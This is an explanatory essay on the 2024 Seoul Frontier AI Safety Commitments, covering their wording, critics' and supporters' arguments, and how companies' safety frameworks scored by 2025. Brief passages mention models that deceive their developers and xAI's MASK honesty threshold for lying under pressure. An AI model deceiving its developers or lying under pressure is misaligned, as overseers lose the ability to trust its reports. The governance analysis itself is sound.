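# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments as self-regulation: the criticisms, the defence and the record

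## What the companies promised in Seoul in May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are eight voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below a limit it had chosen itself. The promises cover only frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. They are not legally binding and are a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules and applies them without a public enforcer. A briefing by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), already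 mentioned critics of this approach two days after the announcement.

### From the White House to Seoul

The promises had two forerunners. In July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House. The fact sheet in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, part of the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) included red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find dangerous behaviour), protecting model weights from theft, and publishing a report on every significant new model. None of them set a level of risk at which a company would stop. The White House called them a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on the same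 issues came into force.

The UK government added the idea of pausing in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of good practices it published on 27 October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first item was "responsible capability scaling", under which a developer sets risk limits in advance, attaches safeguards to each, and prepares to pause if it reaches a limit without the safeguards in place. The government said explicitly that none of the practices were mandatory. Six companies published their safety policies the same day at the government's request (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*).

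Governments asked for less at the summit itself. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting harmful capabilities. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that testing models before and after release was important, but no company committed in it to hand over any particular model. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that four major developers did voluntarily agree at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. According to a Politico report it cites, three of the four had yet to give the promised access to the AI Safety Institute, the British government's testing body (UK AISI from here on), by late April 2024, about a month before the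 companies made the Seoul commitments.

Meanwhile, three developers had written their own safety frameworks. Anthropic (2023) put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. A model could reach level 3 by substantially increasing the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, on the scale of thousands of deaths, beyond what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Anthropic also ruled out relaxing a level merely because a rival's model was just as dangerous.

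OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Under it, OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would keep developing only those that scored high or lower. For biological and chemical weapons, a model scored high if it gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat.

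Google DeepMind announced its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the summit opened (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). METR, a research non-profit that works on testing frontier models, surveyed the field after the summit in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and still found only three detailed examples, including Google DeepMind's. Its list did not include the policies that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had published for Bletchley. The baseline for any claim about what the Seoul promises changed is therefore that three of the sixteen signatories had frameworks on the day.

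### Who signed

The sixteen companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The hosts emphasised the companies' geographic spread. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government drew attention to Zhipu.ai, from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates. Nine of the sixteen were headquartered in the United States and none in Britain.

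Further additions on 7 February 2025, recorded on the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), brought the total to twenty companies. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the newcomers that day as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

### The eight promises

The full text, which survives in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), runs to under a thousand words. The promises fall under three "outcomes". Five concern managing risk:

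- I. Assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and check whether a model has crossed them.
- III. Explain how the company will choose and apply mitigations, meaning measures that lower a risk, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights.
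- IV. Set out what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to and including not building or releasing it.
- V. Keep investing in the ability to do all this.

One concerns accountability, and it is inward-looking:

- VI. Keep to promises I to V, and give named roles and enough resources inside the company to the job.

The last two concern openness:

- VII. Be publicly transparent about how the company is carrying out promises I to VI, with exceptions.
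- VIII. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Almost everything in the commitments depends on the thresholds. A company may define them by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a combination of these. The drafters added that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, but they did not specify who should be able to do so. The British menu of October 2023 was more demanding, as it recommended observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold.

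The wording also gave the companies some discretion. They *will* set thresholds, but they *should* take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain how they arrived at the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so for most signatories it was neither of the two governments that had obtained the promises. Governments did not offer a common threshold for the companies to adopt. According to Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, said on the summit's second day that they aimed to develop shared thresholds before the next summit.

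Promise IV contains the pause commitment, the strongest language in the document. If mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitment makes no exception for cost or for a competitor who goes ahead anyway. But the thresholds apply to the risk that remains after mitigation, so a dangerous ability does not by itself trigger the pause. The companies can continue developing and deploying a model if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. A company that judges its own mitigations sufficient therefore does not have to pause.

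Promise VII, on public transparency, lets a company withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone is therefore not enough; the company has to weigh it against the public's interest in knowing. But the company makes that judgement itself, and outsiders cannot easily check it without seeing what was withheld. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on how promises I and VII fit together, gives examples of the information involved, such as what security steps a developer has taken, which internal teams and outside bodies test its models, and how many weeks or months they get. A company should still give fuller information to trusted actors such as its home government, but only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four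 times in the eight promises.

Promise VIII is even weaker. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part. A company could keep this promise by stating publicly, in one sentence, that outsiders had no role. That admission would be of some use to critics and journalists, but the promise gives nobody a right to inspect the company.

### The other list

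Readers often treat the paragraph before the numbered promises as part of them. In it, the companies affirm their commitment to "current best practices", which follow the White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item: red-teaming, information sharing, protection of unreleased model weights, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, labels for AI-generated content, public reporting of what models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on the world's great challenges.

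Companies usually do the public reporting on this list through a model card, a document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. At the White House, seven companies had agreed to publish a report for every significant public release, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The Seoul commitment on reporting is a single clause that sets no timing and does not require reports to cover testing. A signatory that releases a model without a model card goes most directly against this list. One could argue that it also breaks promise VII, since test results are evidence of how a company carries out its risk assessments.

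### What each company decides for itself

Under the commitments, each signatory sets its own thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and whether its mitigations are good enough, and decides how much of this to publish. The companies may let their approaches "evolve" as the science develops, provided they disclose the change and their reasons in a public update. The commitments set no minimum standard for a revised framework and require no advance notice of changes. A signatory whose best model trails the leaders could also argue that, under the definition of frontier AI, most of the promises do not yet apply to it.

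The text does not provide for an inspector, penalties or a complaints procedure. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak claimed at the announcement that the commitments "ensure" transparency and accountability from the leading companies, but the wording does not support this. The companies did accept one firm deadline. Before the next summit, which began in France on 10 February 2025, they would publish a framework showing how they had met the commitments.

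### A model that crosses the line

Suppose a hypothetical signatory called Brackwater publishes its framework in January 2025. Its threshold for biological weapons is a model that gives someone who has taken an introductory biology course real help in making a known pathogen, unless safeguards reduce the risk. Anyone can check the threshold on Brackwater's website. The reasoning behind it and an example should be there too, if the company has done as it should.

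That summer Brackwater trains a new model. It must test the model before release but can choose whether to test during training. The tests show that, without safeguards, the model gives exactly the help that the framework describes. Only Brackwater's staff and any outside evaluators it has hired know this. The British menu of 2023 had suggested that companies tell the authorities as soon as a model met a threshold, and again before deployment. The Seoul promises don't require either step. They include only a general duty to share fuller information with trusted actors as appropriate.

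Brackwater now follows its framework. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter, tightens the security around the weights and tests the model again. If it concludes that the remaining risk is below the threshold, it may release the model. A biosecurity expert who thinks the filter is too weak can publish an article about it but has nowhere to file a complaint.

If instead the filter fails and Brackwater can find nothing better, the pause commitment applies in full, and the company may neither release the model nor continue developing it. It could still try to rewrite the threshold and publish its reasons. Outsiders could then judge the change by comparing the old and new frameworks, which is probably the most useful check the text gives them.

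If Brackwater holds the model back, the public may never find out. A company may properly keep secret the details of how a model helps to make a pathogen, and it doesn't need to publish a model card for a model it hasn't released. If Brackwater releases the model anyway and leaves the bad result out of its report, its paperwork could look the same as that of a company whose filter worked. UK AISI could tell the difference by repeating the test, provided that Brackwater gave it access to the model.

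## The first arguments for and against, May 2024 to January 2025

One of the first objections was that each company decides for itself whether its model is safe. Fran Bennett was then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. Bennett liked the idea of setting norms, but told the Guardian it was "problematic" for companies to determine what is dangerous and then choose what to do about it. According to TechRepublic (2024), which carried the remarks, Bennett wanted regulation, and institutions that could set limits from the point of view of the people affected.

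The UK government thought it had begun to deal with this at Bletchley, where it announced that governments would have a role in external testing, so companies would no longer be the only judges of their models' safety. At Seoul, supporters relied more on public scrutiny. In the UK government's press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, said he expected the promises to help the public judge whether each company was doing enough.

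That only works if somebody reads the frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) wrote in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, posted on the day of the announcement, that as far as he could tell, people noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had plans and the others didn't, but paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether companies followed them. He thought people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework.

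### The comparison with drug approval

Matt Davies, the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK public policy lead, was more worried about bargaining power. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, he said that companies in a voluntary system "can simply decide to walk away", which gives them all the leverage. On this view, the longer governments rely on voluntary commitments, the more of the rules industry will have written before any legislature acts, and governments may by then be unable to change them. Adding enforcement to the Seoul promises later would solve only part of the problem, because the law would be enforcing the industry's own terms. Davies wanted regulators to have the power to keep a product off the market before governments negotiated any further.

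He took drug regulation as his model. Governments, he argued, began regulating drugs before they had an evidence base. They set a high bar for market approval and let regulators decide whether a company's evidence met it, and the detailed standards developed from there. Drug companies contribute to the testing regime but have never set its terms.

The comparison with drug regulation is most useful on the burden of proof. A drug company can't sell a product without showing that it is safe, but a Seoul signatory can clear its own model for release without showing that the model is safe.

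But it is hard to say what the clinical trial for an AI model would have been in 2024. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky (2024) described the ideal experiment for chemical and biological weapons. Researchers would give determined novices basic equipment and the AI model, give a control group only the equipment, and see which group managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that trial. Researchers could approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen, but this is slow and expensive, so most developers used much simpler tests, such as questions about biology. Because these tests are deliberately easier than the real task, a model that fails them probably can't help much with a weapon, but passing them is only weak evidence that it can.

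A regulator with the powers Davies proposed would have had to approve or refuse models on that evidence. Its early decisions would have rested largely on judgement, and a cautious regulator might have blocked harmless products. This doesn't refute Davies, who argued that the power to refuse should come before the science is ready.

People in industry drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade told Computer Weekly that regulation had never kept up with innovation. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop didn't trust politicians to regulate long-term problems they didn't fully understand, and thought the technology should develop further before governments stepped in. But he wasn't satisfied with the companies either. OpenAI had just disbanded its team on long-term AI risks after about a year, which he called "a complete contradiction".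 He wanted to see companies publicly hold back a specific system for a specific reason.

### A way to put off the law?

Adam Cantwell-Corn, head of campaigns and policy at the campaign group Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that self-regulation was "a classic play by powerful industries" to stave off binding rules. He called the commitments a form of regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

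He also described a slower kind of capture. AI companies fund much of the academic research and control the computing power it needs, so the experts a government might hire have learned the subject largely under the industry's influence. If he was right, passing a law would not be enough, because these experts would advise on it and enforce it. He proposed that governments build expertise that does not depend on company money.

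Ima Bello, who represented the AI-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute at the summits, agreed that there was an element of capture. Nobody would ask pharmaceutical laboratories to write their own rules, she said, let alone make those rules voluntary. Yet she praised the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda, and one of the few where the United States and China met. These views are consistent, since one can want governments and companies to meet and still object to the companies drafting the rules.

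Several supporters saw the commitments as a route to law. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's press release that they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto called them a significant step towards effective regulation. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

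The best evidence that voluntary rules can lead to binding ones came from China. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that working groups of a Chinese industry alliance drew up recommendations and a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, which later became the basis for regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But a government ministry guides that alliance, and Chinese industry initiatives usually follow the state's priorities. The example shows that self-regulation can serve as a draft for law where the government already wants one. It is weaker evidence about countries where companies can lobby against such a law.

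### Promises without consequences

Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told TechRepublic that he found no consequences for breaking the commitments. Nine days after the announcement, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024) argued that companies could violate their frameworks without serious repercussions, and that profit would tempt even well-meaning ones. It called for binding requirements, possibly starting with the makers and owners of AI chips, because chips are scarce and governments can track them. Hendrycks, who directed the centre, had welcomed the commitments as xAI's adviser. The two positions are consistent, because the commitments could be a foundation for regulation without being regulation themselves.

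Critics could also point to earlier promises, such as access to models, which UK AISI was still waiting for, according to Politico. Computer Weekly reported that a week after Seoul, a House of Commons committee said it was "concerned" by such suggestions and asked the government which models the institute had tested. The government's reply, which the committee published on 10 January 2025 as its *1st Special Report* (2025), did not settle the matter. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the government said that UK AISI was working with several developers but that many of the details were commercially sensitive. The government also planned to give the institute a basis in law to strengthen its role in leading *voluntary* collaboration.

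The published Bletchley statement was so loose that it is hard to establish who broke what. The institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, reported that it had conducted several tests before release. The episode is weak evidence that companies break clear promises, but better evidence that outsiders, including a parliamentary committee, cannot find out whether anyone kept a vague one.

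Stein-Perlman's clearer example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that same month. OpenAI said it had evaluated the model under its own Preparedness Framework and rated it medium risk or below. By the day of the Seoul announcement, it had not published the evaluations, or even the summary scorecard it had promised. So one of the three companies with a framework was already late in carrying it out when it signed the new commitments.

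An unnamed reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter replied that it was too simple to say companies could break promises without repercussions. A company that abandons a public commitment looks untrustworthy to customers, regulators and its own staff. If it used the commitment to advertise a product, it may face a claim for deceptive advertising, and a listed company may face one for misleading shareholders. Large organisations also find it harder to dismantle teams and procedures than to create them.

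These consequences are real, but they depend on someone showing that the company broke its word. A court or a journalist could show this much more easily if the company had set a numerical threshold and a date for publishing results than if it had only promised to share information "as appropriate". The reader's argument is therefore strongest for the companies that wrote the most specific frameworks, and the risk of being caught gives a cautious legal department a reason to write a vague one.

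### The case for a first step

The British government defended the commitments mainly by pointing to the range of companies that had signed them. Sunak called it a world first for so many leading companies from different parts of the globe to agree to the same commitments, and said this set a precedent for global standards. A serious argument for including companies from many countries is that if only American companies hold back dangerous models, a competitor elsewhere can release one anyway, and the American companies will have given up business for nothing. Having a Chinese and an Emirati company among the signatories at least begins to address this problem.

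Singer notes that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu.ai signed, and it ranked third in China's market for business customers. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The wording on red-teaming and transparency, the least demanding parts, was similar and sometimes identical to Seoul's, but the Chinese text did not share Seoul's focus on red lines and on what a company does when it reaches one.

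Companies that signed the same text could still apply different standards. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, welcomed the commitments but said that thresholds needed to be interoperable across companies and countries.

Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning researcher who led an international scientific report on AI safety, called the commitments an important step towards an international regime. He particularly welcomed the promise to halt models that pose extreme risks, but said that regulation would "obviously have to" accompany the commitments. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, expected such efforts to be central to strengthening governance and balancing innovation with safety. All these statements come from a UK government press release that gathered favourable comments, so Bengio's caveat is more informative than the praise.

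Stein-Perlman, who had no announcement to promote, still partly thought the commitments were "amazing". He could think of nothing better to ask for, short of every company adopting one specific policy. He then went through the promises company by company and found that, of the three with thresholds, only Anthropic had largely translated one into concrete tests. Google had shared its Gemini model with UK AISI before release, but only with the safety training and filters in place, so testers could learn little about what the model could do without them. No company had explicitly explained what role outsiders played. He also regretted that the commitments did not mention internal use, since much of the danger might come from a company using its own unreleased models to develop AI.

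Karnofsky gave the fullest argument for starting with voluntary practice. He used the term "if-then commitment" for the central rule of the existing frameworks, under which a dangerous capability triggers set protections and the developer delays until they are ready. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting that help, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that couldn't do this should not even keep the model.

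People who disagree about how soon such models will arrive can still agree on a rule like this. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away expects the rule to require little more than some testing. Meanwhile, companies learn which tests are practical and how much security is enough, and regulators can later draw on what worked. In September 2024 Karnofsky sketched a timeline of more voluntary commitments over the next one to two years, then a growing emphasis on formal standards and outside audits, with regulation perhaps in as little as about two years.

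Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea with METR in 2023, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Despite these ties, he conceded most of what the critics wanted. He did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought the law should eventually be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves.

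He also suggested that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. The Seoul pause commitment has no such clause. On paper, the signatories accepted stricter terms than one of the idea's originators thought necessary. This raises the question of whether they would keep to them under pressure.

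### Can anyone measure the risk?

Both sides assumed that a company or a regulator could tell when a model had become too dangerous. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) examined that assumption in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a company infers the level of risk from test scores and red-teaming results. Its safety framework is therefore a kind of measuring instrument, and one can ask whether it measures the right thing and whether different assessors would get the same result from it.

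Kasirzadeh, of Carnegie Mellon University, applied this to the first version of Anthropic's policy, the most comprehensive one available, and found six problems:

- It assessed models one at a time, although an attacker might combine several models that are each safe alone.
- It counted only disasters that a model *directly* causes, leaving out, for example, an arms race that AI helps to set off.
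- Its safety levels had no upper end, unlike the four biosafety levels that inspired them, so the hardest decisions could drift into the future.
- It gave no rigorous justification for defining a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It relied on red-teaming, which can find flaws but can't prove there are none.
- It had no adequate mechanism for holding the developer responsible for a false negative, meaning a dangerous model that the company rates as safe.

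Kasirzadeh proposed revising the frameworks with a wider range of experts, supplementing them with other frameworks, and building them into regulation. But most of the problems on the list would also trouble a public regulator. A law can impose a common definition of catastrophe, but it can't make red-teaming exhaustive. A law could address the last problem more directly than the others, and Kasirzadeh suggested tying a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its risk ratings.

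The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had already examined the frameworks in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the federation's *Scaling AI Safely* found the thresholds underspecified and the mitigations not conservative enough. The Seoul text fixed neither problem. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* offered governments, academics and civil society a way to judge the documents, a practical answer to Stein-Perlman's complaint that nobody was checking.

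### A test from the chemical industry

Other industries had tried self-regulation long before the Seoul commitments. The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, which Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox describes the programme as a response to the industry's poor public image.

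The programme had much in common with the Seoul commitments. Members had to assess their accident risks, write an emergency plan, train their staff and inform the surrounding community (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*). The programme did not specify how well a plant had to perform.

King and Lenox used the programme to test two predictions. One was that shared norms and peer pressure would lead members to cut their emissions faster than companies outside it. The other was that some companies would join for the reputation and carry on as before. They compared the toxic emissions that members and non-members reported and found that members improved no faster, and if anything more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

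By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report and credits the research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. He found that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks on compliance, and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The Seoul commitments did not require impartial checks, and the pressure on companies would depend on politics.

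The parallel has limits. Chemical plants' emissions can be measured every year, so researchers could compare members of the voluntary programme with non-members. There is no comparable record for AI companies, and one might ignore its framework for years before anything went wrong, which makes slacking easier. On the other hand, journalists and rivals watch OpenAI or Google individually, whereas a small chemical firm could shelter behind the reputation of a large association. Chemical companies were also subject to environmental law. In most places the Seoul signatories had no equivalent law on catastrophic AI risk, so there would be less to fall back on if the voluntary rules failed.

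### What each case predicts

Both sides could expect most companies to publish something by the Paris deadline, since a document is easy to produce and its absence is easy to spot. The number of frameworks is therefore weak evidence of who was right. If Bennett and the other critics were right, the frameworks should be vague where precision would bind the company, set high thresholds and give outsiders little to do. On Garfinkel and Karnofsky's view, companies should borrow from the better early frameworks when writing later ones, revisions should make the frameworks more specific, and outside assessors should be able to tell good frameworks from bad ones.

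Competition is a harder test. The Center for AI Safety's argument implies that when a rival gets ahead, companies will loosen their thresholds, cut testing short or release models without the promised reports, and that little will happen to them. The reply about reputational and legal consequences implies that companies will mostly keep their specific promises, even when this means a delay. A company's public decision to hold back a valuable model because it had crossed a threshold would be strong evidence for the defence. The absence of such a public decision would be weaker evidence against it, because a company can hold a model back without telling anyone, and its models may not have reached the threshold. If companies did weaken their commitments under pressure, this would count little against Karnofsky's argument, because he expected voluntary promises to be insufficient.

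Cantwell-Corn's theory predicts that companies will cite their voluntary commitments as a reason not to legislate, and will fight bills that would make those commitments binding. Bengio, Hendrycks and Karnofsky hoped instead that governments would turn tested practice into legal duties. Davies also thought that a law might come and might resemble the frameworks, so his prediction is easy to confuse with their hope. A statute that merely obliges each company to publish a framework and follow it would fit both. The distinguishing test is whether a regulator can reject a company's threshold as too lax or keep its model off the market.

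## The Paris deadline of February 2025 and how the frameworks scored

When the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not done everything they had promised. This count comes from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that compared each company's published policy with the Seoul commitments and announced its results on 19 February.

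The group's online tracker also gave letter grades. Anthropic got the highest, a B-, and six companies got an F. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, told readers not to take the grades too seriously, describing them as one opinionated view of how good the commitments were on paper and, where he had evidence, in practice. The count of ten is more reliable because anyone can check a framework for the promised parts, but it still depends on how strictly one reads. Meta failed even though it had published a framework a week before the deadline.

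The Midas Project judged the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

Johnston called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward". He had heard people hope that companies would compete to be the safest, to attract staff and win public trust, but he saw little urgency about that. Others hoped that companies would try out different practices and governments would turn the best into law, which was roughly Karnofsky's argument. As far as Johnston could see, however, the frameworks differed mostly in how vague they were.

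### Conditions that Seoul did not contain

Johnston objected in particular to two disclaimers in frameworks published just before the deadline. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Meta promised to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from hackers, but only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought Meta's wording reduced the promise to doing whatever suited the company. The Seoul text has no line that lets companies off if their rivals do worse or if safety doesn't pay, and Johnston asked sarcastically whether he had missed one.

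Google's argument was that if one company secures its model but a rival's equally capable model is easy to steal, a terrorist will steal the rival's, and the first company's precautions will have achieved little. Karnofsky had suggested an escape clause for similar reasons. But Google had already signed a pause commitment without one. Publishing the disclaimer didn't break that commitment, but Google would break it by relying on the disclaimer to go ahead with a model whose risks were above its own threshold. Until that happens, an outsider can't tell which of the two documents Google would follow.

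Meta further limited its definition of a critical risk to models that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Once a competitor has released a model that can do the same, Meta's model arguably no longer qualifies. By May 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic admitted the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Its 2023 policy had ruled that out.

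### OpenAI marks its own work

On 7 February 2025 OpenAI published a progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI met the Paris deadline with its framework from December 2023, written five months before the Seoul summit, and left the limits unchanged. It was working on a revision for later in the year.

OpenAI had more to report on outside testing, since the American and British safety institutes had evaluated two of its models, o1-preview and o1. A committee of its board could now also delay a release. OpenAI listed its system cards, its name for model cards, and dated the one for GPT-4o to August 2024, about three months after the release that Stein-Perlman had complained about. The progress report did not mention that the card was late, the kind of omission to expect when a company assesses itself.

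### Twelve of twenty, or ten of sixteen

METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's online list had the same twelve names in December 2025. Six signatories had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

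Twenty companies had signed by February 2025. Twelve had published full frameworks, two had published partial documents, and six had published nothing. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, joined after Seoul. Among the original sixteen, ten had published a framework, IBM and Samsung had published partial documents, and four had published nothing. "Ten of sixteen" appears as a measure of both success and failure because METR's list shows ten that published a framework, while the Midas Project counted ten that fell short of the full promise. If all six companies that satisfied Johnston were among the ten with frameworks, then he found the other four companies' frameworks inadequate.

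By the end of 2025, nine of the eleven American signatories had published frameworks, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, could not find any from the seventeen Chinese companies that had signed the domestic commitments of December 2024 either. This geographic gap weakens the British government's case more than any grade does, because that case rested mainly on the signatories' geographic spread.

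Some frameworks also lacked the most important parts. In March 2025 METR found that nine of the twelve documents set thresholds based on what a model can do, eight gave conditions for halting deployment, and seven gave conditions for halting development. By METR's December update, nine covered halting deployment and eight covered halting development. The Seoul companies had promised to halt both if necessary, but only six frameworks provided for both.

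### The xAI draft

One of the twelve frameworks in March, xAI (2025), barely qualified as one. It was an eight-page draft, published in February, that applied only to future models "not currently in development". Its table of thresholds had "X%" in place of firm figures, with an example in brackets. For a test of practical virology the example was 15%, well below the 35.4% that the best language models had scored by January 2025 and the 22.1% that expert virologists averaged. If xAI had adopted that figure, a new model as capable as its competitors would have needed safeguards that cut its score by more than half.

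xAI promised an updated version within three months. It missed the date, 10 May, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the Midas Project's findings. The version that xAI (2025) dated 20 August kept most of the dangerous-knowledge tests but attached no limits to them. In their place were two thresholds for behaviour. A model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie.

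The Seoul text permits thresholds of this kind. The first is a number that can be checked. The second is hard to take seriously as a limit on catastrophic risk, because a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass. For cyberattacks, xAI set no number and relied on training its models to refuse. The final version was more specific than the draft, though, about how someone might build a biological or chemical weapon. It listed five stages that xAI had worked out with outside experts, and filters would block help at each one.

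### Sixty-five criteria

The most detailed assessment came from SaferAI in December 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which meant 780 separate judgements. They took the criteria from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings:

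- identifying risks;
- analysing them, including setting thresholds;
- treating them with mitigations;
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

Each criterion had a checklist and a score from 0% (the company doesn't mention it) to 100%. Firm wording scored higher than hedged wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two more reviewed them for consistency.

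Anthropic came top with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. (These are the figures in the revised text of 2026. The first version had Anthropic at 35%.) The overall scores line up well with METR's record of which frameworks contain conditions for halting:

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Condition for halting deployment | Condition for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
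| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

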